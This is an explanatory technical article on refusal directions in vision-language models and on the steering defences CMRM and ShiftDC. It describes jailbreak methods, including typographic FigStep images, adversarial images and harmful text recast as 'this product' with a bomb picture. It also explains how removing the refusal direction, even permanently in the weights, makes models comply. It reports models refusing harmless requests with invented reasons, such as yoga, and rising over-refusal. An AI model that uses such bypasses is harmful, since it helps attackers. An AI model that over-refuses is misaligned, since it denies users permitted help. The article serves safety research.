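# Refusal directions and safety steering in vision-language models

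## How vision-language models refuse, and what a refusal direction is

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. Developers usually build a VLM from a finished chat model, called the language backbone, by adding parts that turn pictures into vectors the backbone can process like words. The backbone has normally been trained, mostly on text, to refuse harmful requests such as how to build a bomb. A VLM will often answer a harmful request that comes with a picture, even though its backbone refuses the same request without the picture.

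Research on text-only models offers a way to study this failure. Refusal in a chat model depends largely on a single direction, a pattern of numbers in the model's internal state that researchers can add to make the model refuse or erase to make it comply. If the same direction still works when the harmful content is in an image, researchers can use it as a defence without retraining the model or collecting thousands of harmful pictures. If it fails, the image is presumably changing the internal state in a way that text does not, and researchers can try to measure the change.

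### From pixels to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a fixed table. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. A vision-language model also has to represent a picture as vectors in the same sequence.

The open model LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, shows the basic design. A vision encoder $g$ cuts the image $X_v$ into square patches and computes a feature vector for each. A projector, here a single matrix $W$, then converts these features to the length of a word embedding:

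$$H_v = W Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v).$$

The resulting vectors $H_v$ are the visual tokens. They join the embeddings of the user's words in one sequence, which the backbone processes as a whole.

LLaVA-1.5, the version that many safety studies test, keeps this design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the input resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. One image then becomes 576 visual tokens, as *Visual Funnel* (2025) notes, so a ten-word question can share the context with hundreds of vectors that don't come from the model's vocabulary. InstructBLIP uses only 32 visual tokens per image. The more recent Qwen3-VL family merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the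 backbone's first three layers.

Training usually begins with the projector alone. Liu and colleagues froze LLaVA's encoder and backbone and trained $W$ on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained $W$ and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of conversations and questions about images. The Qwen Team also started with the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained every component on roughly a trillion more. The first stage trains the model to produce the right caption, which doesn't require a photograph of a pipe bomb to have the same representation as the words "pipe bomb".

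### How an image carries harm

An attacker can generate a picture of the harmful thing with a text-to-image model, or find a photograph of it, and rewrite the question to refer to the picture. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, give the example of changing "How to make a bomb?" to "How to make this product?" and attaching a picture of a bomb.

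Typographic images contain written words and can be made with an image editor. FigStep, a well-known attack that uses them, renders the forbidden instruction as a heading above an empty numbered list and asks the model to fill in the steps.

Adversarial perturbations take more work because the attacker has to optimise the pixels against a model, usually one with open weights, until the image pushes the model towards a harmful answer. The result may look like an ordinary photograph with some noise, and one image can work for many different requests.

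*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) compared the effects of typographic images and pictures on LLaVA-1.5. Typographic images raised the share of harmful answers above the text-only baseline in all 13 scenarios, by an average of over 30% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 28.3% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Pictures generated by Stable Diffusion had a smaller effect, raising the share in 10 scenarios for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. Combining the two produced the highest share of harmful answers in most scenarios.

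It also matters where the harm is stated. Explicit harm is stated in the text, as when a user asks for bomb instructions and attaches a photograph of a beach or a blank square. With implicit harm, the text alone would be harmless, and only the image reveals what the user wants. FigStep is implicit because its harmful words exist only as pixels. SceneSafetyBench, a set of 400 image-question pairs from *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), is also implicit because it keeps the aim of each original harmful question but expresses it through a scene. Misunderstanding the image can't explain why a model fails on bomb instructions with a blank image, but a model that fails on an implicit request may simply not have worked out what the user is asking for.

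### Measuring safety and its cost

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. A second model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. For example, *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content. Refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, which researchers commonly count by searching the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A high refusal rate is good on harmful requests but counts as over-refusal on harmless ones.

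ASR and refusal rate on the same harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because a model may misread the image and give an irrelevant reply, which counts as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (2024) reports that some models had a low ASR partly because they read text in images poorly and mistook harmful instructions for harmless ones. A defence that impairs a model's ability to interpret images can make it look safe for the same reason, so studies also report utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks.

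A handful of benchmarks recur, the first four for safety and the rest for utility:

- MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 image-text pairs, by the count in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), with innocuous text and the harm in the image.
- HADES has 750 harmful instructions on violence, self-harm, animals, privacy and finance, each with a related image.
- FigStep has harmful instructions written out as typographic images.
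- VLSafe has openly harmful text requests alongside ordinary photographs.
- MM-Vet has open-ended questions that call for several skills at once, such as reading a sign and then doing arithmetic.
- MME has yes-or-no questions on perception and simple reasoning.
- MMMU has university-level questions with charts, diagrams and other figures; MMMU-Pro is a harder version.

### Why safety training on text may not cover images

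*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) offered an early explanation for why VLMs become less safe: their training data contains harmful examples, and the backbone forgets some of its earlier safety training as it learns to handle images. Lee and colleagues tested the role of harmful data by filtering unsafe text and images out of LLaVA's training data before adapting Llama 2 Chat 7B to vision. The average attack success rate (ASR) on text benchmarks still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and the adapted model reached 96.2% on image benchmarks, so harmful data cannot be the only cause.

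More safety training on text did not fix the failure on images either. Lee and colleagues trained another VLM, built on the Tulu 2 backbone, on text-only safety preferences. Its ASR fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on images. Training on preference data that included images lowered ASR on images to 14.0%, but it also increased over-refusal. On XSTest, a text benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 14.4% to 42.0%.

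Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared text and images more directly in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, blood, pornography and similar content, had a VLM write a caption for each, and asked models to describe the content given either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat refused on 86.9% of the gun captions, close to the 86.4% of its backbone, but on only 5.7% of the gun images. The pattern held for all three VLMs tested. One may doubt that a model *should* refuse to describe a photograph of a knife or a cigarette, and part of the gap may come from models treating image description as routine work. Still, the same models refused when given the captions, so some of their refusal behavior did not carry over from text to images.

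On text, Xu and colleagues found the backbone's safety almost intact, while Lee and colleagues found it badly weakened. The two studies used different models and tests. Most of the rise that Lee and colleagues measured comes from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get around safety training, which is a much harder test than a plain caption.

To find out where the loss happens, Xu and colleagues first looked for the layers at which refusal begins on text. They converted the model's state after each layer into a prediction of the next word, and found the first layer at which words like "sorry" gained more probability than any other word in the vocabulary. Blocking the flow of information from the harmful words at those layers reduced refusal more than blocking it elsewhere. They then compared the model's states for images and for captions with the same meaning, and found that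 they diverged at these same layers. They argue that the refusal mechanism is still intact, but that images reach it in a form that doesn't trigger it.

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) also found a gap at the language model's input. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, they measured the distance between visual tokens and word embeddings in a LLaVA model and found it was more than 30 times the distance between word embeddings. Across a few open models, a wider gap correlated with more unsafe answers (0.71), though this is weak evidence with so few models. They also tried narrowing the gap. Adding a penalty on the distance while training the projector cut unsafe answers by up to 16.3% on LLaVA-1.5, without any safety data.

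### The refusal direction in text

These explanations all concern activations. An activation is the vector that a model holds at a given layer and token position, written $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ for input $t$, layer $l$ and position $i$. In models of the size discussed here, it contains several thousand numbers. Safety studies usually use the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to begin its reply.

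The idea of a refusal direction in its present form comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they ran 128 harmful instructions from several safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. Then they averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

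$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The vector $r$ is the difference in means. Its length is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat r$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. There is a separate $r$ for each layer and each token position after the instruction, where the chat format places a few fixed markers before the reply. Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal while otherwise disturbing the model least.

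Changing activations while the model runs, without touching its weights, is known as steering. One can add the direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$, or remove it:

$$x' = x + \alpha \hat r \quad \text{(adding)}, \qquad x' = x - (\hat r^{\top} x)\,\hat r \quad \text{(removing)}.$$

The scalar $\hat r^{\top} x$ measures how far the activation $x$ extends along the refusal direction. Removal subtracts that component and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Arditi and colleagues added the full $r$, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to the length of $r$, only at the layer it came from, but they removed the direction at every layer. They applied both operations at all token positions.

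Removing the direction tested whether it is necessary for refusal. On 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, models that had refused nearly everything now largely complied. When the direction was added to test whether it is sufficient, the models began to refuse on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, sometimes with invented reasons. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

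Removal can also be made permanent in the weights. Replacing each matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ whose output feeds the activations with $W_{\text{out}} - \hat r \hat r^{\top} W_{\text{out}}$ stops the model from producing the direction. Arditi and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for under $5 of computing, and scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. However, a model can still refuse without this direction, so it is not strictly necessary. With the direction removed and no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation), Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the figure was 4.4%.

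The method also doesn't settle what the direction represents. It contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and since the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, the contrast doesn't separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and used "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does.

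### Recognising harm and refusing it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. They collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, because harmfulness and refusal don't coincide in these cases. They then checked whether the activations for these instructions were closer to those for harmful requests the model refused or harmless ones it answered.

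At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted were grouped with those it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's closing markers, they were grouped with the other requests it answered. The closing markers themselves seem to affect refusal, because models refuse much less without them.

The difference in means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gives a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues reported in their conference slides that the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so observing the model's behaviour is not enough to tell them apart.

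The clustering could also mean that the model misclassified the harmless requests it refused as harmful, and that both positions encode harm. The researchers raised this objection in a longer write-up. To test it, they appended a question to each instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

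The cake result is slightly less clear than it looks, because a direction that pushes the model towards refusal words will favour "No" however the model judges the cake. The bomb result is more informative. The model originally began its answer with "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", which denies that a bomb could cause harm. This is consistent with a direction that mainly produces the language of refusal, but not with one that represents danger.

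Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal, so the model answered even though the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Harmfulness directions also varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did.

A VLM can therefore fail in two ways. An image might prevent the model from detecting the harm, or the model might detect the harm and still not refuse. A defence against one failure could do little against the other.

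### An example in two dimensions

As a simplified example, suppose an activation has only two coordinates. Harmless text requests average $(0,0)$ and harmful ones average $(4,0)$, so the difference in means is $r = (4,0)$ and the unit direction is $\hat r = (1,0)$. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 2, halfway between the averages.

A harmful request written as text has an activation at $(3,0)$, and the model refuses it. When the user moves part of the request into an image, the activation shifts by $(-2,2)$ to $(1,2)$. The first coordinate, which measures the component along the refusal direction, has fallen from 3 to 1. This is below the threshold, so the model answers. The second coordinate represents everything else the image adds, such as its colours and objects, or the presence of an image.

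Adding the direction with strength 2 moves the activation from $(1,2)$ to $(3,2)$. The model refuses again, and the information in the second coordinate is unchanged. But the same addition moves an average harmless request from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, which is at the threshold, and a strength of 4 moves it to $(4,0)$, the position of the average harmful request. This is how steering every input by the same amount causes over-refusal. Removing the direction sets the first coordinate to zero, so $(3,0)$ becomes $(0,0)$, $(1,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$, and the model refuses neither.

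Many studies report the cosine similarity between an activation and the refusal direction, which ignores the activation's length. This measure can fall even when the activation has not moved along the refusal direction. If the direction is $(1,0)$, the cosine is 1 for $(3,0)$ and about 0.45 for $(1,2)$. An image that changed only the second coordinate, from $(3,0)$ to $(3,2)$, would lower the cosine to about 0.83, although the component along the refusal direction would still be 3.

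Zou and colleagues found that real images shift activations, and D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) showed in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that directions learned from text can work on images. Which repair makes sense depends on how much of the shift runs along the first coordinate and how much along the second.

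## CMRM: subtracting the average effect of an image

VLMs may answer harmful requests because any image, whatever it shows, moves the model's activations out of the region that safety training on text covered. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang et al., 2024) made an early case for this explanation. It proposed Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), which measures how a meaningless image changes the activations and then subtracts that change.

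They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, a similar model trained on more detailed captions. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* introduced LLaVA-1.5 in October 2023, and ShareGPT4V dates from the same year. All three models combine the vision encoder CLIP with the chat model Vicuna, so agreement among them is weak evidence about newer VLMs with other backbones.

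### Five versions of the same request

Liu and colleagues gave the models each harmful request in five versions: with its original image, with a blank image, with heavy random noise added to the original image, with a caption in place of the image, and as text alone.

The requests came from two sets. VLSafe has 1,110 requests, which the model can answer without looking at their photographs. The second set, JailbreakLLMs, has 330 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other websites, which the researchers paired with everyday photographs. In both sets the harm is explicit. Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers, which gave these attack success rates (ASR) on VLSafe:

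| Model | Original image | Blank image | Noise | Caption | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53% | 56.87% | 57.21% | 5.52% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80% | 38.51% | 32.88% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 52.36% | 55.29% | 5.32% | 4.13% |

The content of the image hardly matters, since a blank image raises the attack success rate (ASR) about as much as a photograph does, and raises it more on the 13-billion-parameter model. Describing the photograph in words raises the ASR only slightly. The effect of adding an image is smaller on JailbreakLLMs, where the photograph raised the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 12.73% on text alone to 21.52%.

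The five versions don't rule out that part of the damage comes from input length, because an image adds far more tokens than a short caption does. A version with several hundred meaningless text tokens would have tested this.

To see how images affected the models' activations, the researchers took the activation at the last prompt token in the top layer and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotting the first two reduces thousands of dimensions to two. In these plots, the two kinds of text input were separate from the three kinds of image input in all three models, most clearly on VLSafe. Zou and colleagues later found the same separation with their own data.

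Some separation is unavoidable, because a model that can describe pictures must be in a different state when it receives one. The map also contained only harmful requests, so it couldn't show whether images make them harder to tell apart from harmless ones. *VLM-Guard* (2025), whose authors include CMRM's first author, plotted both kinds of request for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two kinds were largely distinct without an image, but less so when each request came with a blank image. On 100 harmful instructions, adding the blank image raised ASR from 15% to 34%.

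Neither map shows that the shift *causes* the unsafe answers. Testing this requires undoing the shift and checking whether the model refuses again.

### Deriving the correction

Liu and colleagues started by assuming that the activation for a request with an image is an ideal activation plus an unwanted shift. The ideal activation, $x^*$, would contain the useful information from the image but stay within the range the backbone knows from text. They estimated the shift by comparing the same text with a blank image and with no image:

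$$x_{\text{img}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x_{\text{blank}} - x_{\text{text}}).$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1 in the derivation, sets how much of the measured shift is present. Solving for the ideal activation gives the correction:

$$x^* = x_{\text{img}} - \alpha\,(x_{\text{blank}} - x_{\text{text}}) = x_{\text{img}} + \alpha\,(x_{\text{text}} - x_{\text{blank}}).$$

The paper's general formula matches this, but its final step has a sign error. That step defines a shifting vector $v = x_{\text{text}} - x_{\text{blank}}$, which points from the blank image towards text, and then subtracts it. This moves the activation further from text, the opposite of the stated aim. The 2025 conference version has the same error. The correct step would either add $v$ or define it as $x_{\text{blank}} - x_{\text{text}}$ and subtract it. The experiments presumably used the correct sign, since another plot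 in the paper shows the corrected activations moving towards those for text.

CMRM has two forms. The per-sample form computes a new $v$ for every request, which takes two extra passes over the prompt, one with a blank image and one with no image. The dataset-level form computes one $v$ per layer in advance from a set of examples, called the anchor set, and uses it for every input. Both forms correct the last token's activation.

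The dataset-level vector is meant to capture the typical effect of an image, but the researchers computed it as the first principal component of the differences $x_{\text{text}} - x_{\text{blank}}$ over the anchor set, rather than as their average. PCA normally subtracts the mean first. If it did here, the component is the direction in which the differences vary most, which need not be the direction they have in common. A principal component also has no natural sign or length, so anyone reimplementing CMRM from the formula has to choose both. Averaging the differences would have avoided these problems.

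The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the correction at work. The harmful request sat at $(3,0)$ as text and at $(1,2)$ with its image, and the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2. Suppose a blank image shifts activations by $(-2,1.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected activation is

$$(1,2) - (-2,1.5) = (3,0.5),$$

and the model refuses again. With the wrong sign the result would be $(-1,3.5)$, even further from refusal. With $\alpha = 2$ it would be $(5,-1)$, which overshoots the original text activation in both coordinates.

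### Results on three models

For the main tests, the researchers set aside 20% of each safety set as anchor data and added samples from LLaVA-Bench-COCO, which contains open-ended questions about photographs. They measured utility on LLaVA-Bench-COCO, where GPT-4 scores answers against reference answers, and on ScienceQA, which contains multiple-choice school science questions. The ASR figures below are for requests with their original images.

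| Model and correction | ASR, VLSafe | ASR, JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-Bench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 61.53% | 21.52% | 79.20 | 68.03 |
| dataset-level | 5.41% | 8.33% | 78.70 | 65.89 |
| per-sample | 3.15% | 4.55% | 77.30 | 66.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 31.80% | 12.42% | 89.70 | 73.10 |
| dataset-level | 4.95% | 4.92% | 90.50 | 73.20 |
| per-sample | 0.79% | 3.03% | 89.60 | 72.65 |
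| ShareGPT4V, none | 57.09% | 19.32% | 92.30 | 66.73 |
| dataset-level | 1.91% | 3.79% | 90.10 | 65.24 |
| per-sample | 1.46% | 1.14% | 91.40 | 66.13 |

ASR fell sharply in every case, and no utility score dropped by more than 2.2 points. The per-sample form was safer throughout this table. It also added little time, increasing LLaVA-1.5-7B's average response time on VLSafe from 1.13 to 1.42 seconds. Fine-tuning the same model on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images, lowered ASR on VLSafe further, to between 0.23% and 2.03% depending on the training recipe. However, fine-tuning requires labelled data and retraining.

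The dataset-level vector also worked on data it didn't come from. With VLSafe alone as the anchor set, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 6.06% on JailbreakLLMs, lower than with the mixed anchor set. ShareGPT4V's ASR was higher than with the mixed set, at 6.82% instead of 3.79%, but still far below its uncorrected 19.32%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's utility score rose to 82.90, and this score is more reliable because the VLSafe anchor set contained nothing from LLaVA-Bench.

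The method depends on correcting nearly all layers. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave an ASR of 16.94% on VLSafe, compared with 4.32% when all layers were corrected. A strength of $\alpha = 1$ worked well across models. Higher values sometimes lowered ASR further but often hurt utility.

### Does it restore the text behaviour?

Liu and colleagues present CMRM as recovering the safety the backbone already has. Blank images can test this, because the per-sample correction with $\alpha = 1$ turns the activation for a blank image into exactly the activation for text alone. A smaller $\alpha$ gives an activation between the two. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on JailbreakLLMs, the corrected ASR was 4.17%, although one would expect it to lie between the rates for text alone (12.73%) and for a blank image (23.94%).

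So the correction does more than restore the text behaviour. One possible reason is that corrections accumulate, because each layer receives an already corrected activation from the previous one and then has its own full correction applied. Another is that some answers counted as safe aren't refusals. In the paper's sample replies to a request for ways to hurt people with skis on a slope, the per-sample form with $\alpha = 0.7$ produced a proper refusal, but with $\alpha = 1$ it produced "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." The dataset-level form with $\alpha = 2$ produced "I am not sure about something". The last two replies are harmless, so both would lower ASR, but they look more like confusion than a restored ability to recognise harmful requests. The paper doesn't report how common such replies were.

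CMRM has a more basic difficulty with implicit harm. It moves the activation towards the one that the text alone would produce, which helps when the text is openly harmful, as in VLSafe and JailbreakLLMs. But when only the image is harmful, as in FigStep, CMRM moves the activation towards that of a harmless request.

Yang and colleagues tested CMRM on both kinds of harm, using a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Average ASR across seven tests fell only from 50.4% to 45.2%. On harmful text requests from HADES with adversarially perturbed images, ASR fell from 59.1% to 41.0%. But it rose from 59.0% to 62.8% on FigStep, and from 30.4% to 32.8% on the typographic images of MM-SafetyBench. These increases are small, but they fit the argument that the correction restores nothing useful when the text is harmless.

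### What the subtraction removes

Subtracting the effect of a blank image may harm vision, even though a blank image has no objects in it. CMRM subtracts the difference between a blank image and no image, which includes everything the model does differently when it receives a picture. Some of these changes may weaken refusal, and others may help the model use the picture, for instance by preparing it to answer from the image. If these changes share directions with the content of real images, the subtraction also removes part of that content.

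In the two-dimensional example, the correction restored the first coordinate from 1 to 3, but it also reduced the second from 2 to 0.5. Refusal required only the first change. The second removed three quarters of what the image had added outside the refusal direction. If the model needed that information to read a sign or count objects, its answers would get worse.

Like any steering of fixed strength, the dataset-level correction can also push harmless requests towards refusal. Liu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal separately, although frequent refusals would have lowered their utility scores.

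Those scores are weaker evidence about vision than they appear, because more than half of the standard ScienceQA test set (2,224 of 4,241 questions) has no image, and the main anchor set included samples from LLaVA-Bench. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested the per-sample form on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that the model's MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 15.3. Four months after CMRM, Zou and colleagues proposed a refinement that subtracts only the part of the shift that lies along a safety direction and keeps the rest of the image's effect.

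## ShiftDC: do images make harmful requests look safe?

Zou and colleagues released a refinement called Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC) in February 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year. It is based on the hypothesis that an image moves a harmful request's activation towards those of harmless requests, so the model mistakes the request for a harmless one and answers it. They call this safety perception distortion.

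### Replacing the image with a caption

Testing the hypothesis requires two versions of a request that mean the same thing, one with an image and one without. To make the version without an image, Zou and colleagues had the VLM, given the image and the user's request, write a caption to replace the image. They left the user's question unchanged. Deleting the image without adding a caption would have removed the harm from requests where the harm is implicit.

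The harmful half of the ShiftDC data came from MM-SafetyBench. The researchers sampled 160 requests from the eight scenarios with clear-cut harm, such as fraud and malware, and paired each in turn with a generated picture, a typographic image and a combination of the two. They left out political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, because models tend to answer those requests even without an image. The harmless half was 160 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, part of LLaVA's training data, with matching typographic versions.

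A caption can omit details or describe the harm more plainly than the picture shows it. The difference between the two versions therefore comes partly from differences in content and partly from the effect of having an image.

### Can a classifier find the harm?

A linear probe is a classifier that uses a flat boundary to separate two groups of activations. Zou and colleagues trained one at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

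With captions, the probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on the image versions reached only about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers applied the text-trained probes to the image versions, accuracy was about 60%, and most errors were harmful requests labelled as safe. The probes gave that label to about 70% of harmful requests and about 95% of harmless ones.

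The text-trained probes' errors fit a shift towards "safe". But if every image added the same vector to the activation, a probe trained on images would do as well as one trained on text. In the two-dimensional example, a shift of $(-2,2)$ moves the harmless average from $(0,0)$ to $(-2,2)$ and the harmful average from $(4,0)$ to $(2,2)$. The averages are still 4 apart, and a new boundary between them would work as well as the old one. The 65% accuracy suggests that images also mix the two groups, in which case subtracting one fixed vector can't separate them again.

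The two halves of the data come from different datasets, so a probe could reach 90% on text partly by detecting the style of MM-SafetyBench. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) warns that safety labels can follow an image's identity, its pixel statistics or the wording of a request. Such shortcuts don't easily explain the probes' poor result on images, though, because the image versions had the same questions and the pictures added further differences between the datasets that a probe could have used.

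### Larger shifts and successful attacks

To measure the shift towards "safe", Zou and colleagues computed a safety direction from the captioned requests at each layer:

$$s = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}.$$

This is a difference in means like the one Arditi and colleagues used, but it points the opposite way, from harmful to harmless. The image-induced shift is the activation with the image minus the activation with the caption:

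$$m = x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}}.$$

They averaged $m$ over groups of harmful requests and took the average's cosine similarity with $s$. The cosine was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed. Adding a blank image to the harmful text requests also gave a positive cosine, and some of those requests succeeded, which fits CMRM's blank-image results.

This correlation doesn't establish that the shift causes the failures. The researchers sorted the attacks by outcome before measuring them, so the groups have an ASR of 100% and 0% by definition. They also measured the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues found that at this position in text models, harmful requests the model is about to answer cluster with harmless ones. A model about to comply for a reason unrelated to the shift could therefore show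 the same high cosine.

A direction can also separate two groups well without controlling behaviour. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites several such findings, including one in which differences in means did best at detecting a concept but did worse than other methods at steering. A better test is to remove the shift along $s$ and see whether the model refuses.

### Removing only the safety component

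The part of the image-induced shift that lies along $s$ is its projection:

$$m_s = \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s.$$

ShiftDC subtracts this part from the activation:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{img}} - m_s.$$

In the two-dimensional example, let the captioned request be at $(3,0)$ and the version with the image at $(1,2)$. The shift is $m = (-2,2)$. The harmless average is $(0,0)$ and the harmful average is $(4,0)$, so the safety direction is $s = (-4,0)$. Then $m \cdot s = 8$ and $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 16$, which gives

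$$m_s = \tfrac{8}{16}(-4,0) = (-2,0), \qquad \hat{x} = (1,2) - (-2,0) = (3,2).$$

The first coordinate is back above the threshold of 2, so the model refuses. The second coordinate is still 2, so everything the image added outside the safety direction is intact. CMRM reduced this coordinate to 0.5.

ShiftDC also avoids two problems with CMRM's formula. The sign and length of the direction $s$ don't affect $m_s$, and there is no strength $\alpha$ to choose, because the size of the correction depends on the input.

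The formula has another consequence. Taking the dot product of the corrected activation with $s$ gives

$$\hat{x} \cdot s = x_{\text{img}} \cdot s - m \cdot s = x_{\text{cap}} \cdot s.$$

After the correction, the activation lies exactly as far along the safety direction as the captioned version does. ShiftDC thus takes its safety signal from the caption and everything else from the image. The corrected activation should favour refusal if the caption describes a bomb, but the correction can't supply what makes a request harmful if the caption misses it.

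ShiftDC also limits over-refusal. Suppose a harmless request is at $(0,0)$ with a caption and at $(-1,3)$ with its image. ShiftDC moves it to $(0,3)$, well below the refusal threshold. Adding a fixed 4 along the refusal direction would instead move it to $(3,3)$ and cause a refusal.

### Extra passes and choice of layers

For each request, the model first writes a caption, then processes the captioned version to obtain its activations. The second step is quick because the model doesn't generate a reply. ShiftDC increased LLaVA-1.5-7B's average time per response from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds on MM-SafetyBench and from 0.40 to 0.65 seconds on MME.

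Correcting from the first layer onwards worked worst, perhaps because early layers don't yet represent harm along a clear direction. Starting in the middle layers gave the lowest ASR, and correcting only the last ten layers wasn't enough. Zou and colleagues' published code corrects layers 10 to 31. It records the activations for the image and the caption beforehand, so it appears to calculate each layer's correction from an uncorrected run. As with CMRM, the corrections may accumulate from layer to layer, and later activations may move past the caption's position.

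### Results on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep

Zou and colleagues tested five models on all 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench. Each cell below gives the average ASR without and with ShiftDC, and the text column gives the ASR for the benchmark's text-only questions.

| Model | Text only | Generated pictures | Typographic images | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% → 38.0% | 69.3% → 39.7% | 70.5% → 43.6% |
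| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% → 30.1% | 60.5% → 32.1% | 58.4% → 34.6% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% → 40.5% | 72.0% → 43.3% | 72.4% → 44.6% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% → 37.1% | 69.0% → 41.7% | 69.7% → 46.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% → 43.0% | 74.4% → 45.4% | 76.4% → 46.1% |

The text figure for Qwen-VL is probably a copying error, since it matches LLaVA-1.5-7B's in every scenario.

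Before any defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B was no less safe on average with generated pictures alone (45.4% ASR) than with text (49.2%), while typographic images gave an ASR of 69.3%. The paper describes the effect of generated pictures as a slight increase, but average ASR fell on three of the five models. The effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B varied widely by scenario, with ASR rising from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity and falling from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware. If images in general made harmful requests look safe, one would expect a more consistent rise.

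The averages are high even with ShiftDC because they include the five scenarios on politics and professional advice. ASR stayed above 90% on most of these with or without an image, and Zou and colleagues argue that ShiftDC can't restore a refusal the backbone never learned. On the eight scenarios with clear-cut harm, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR for typographic images from about 53% to 10%, below the 22% for text-only questions.

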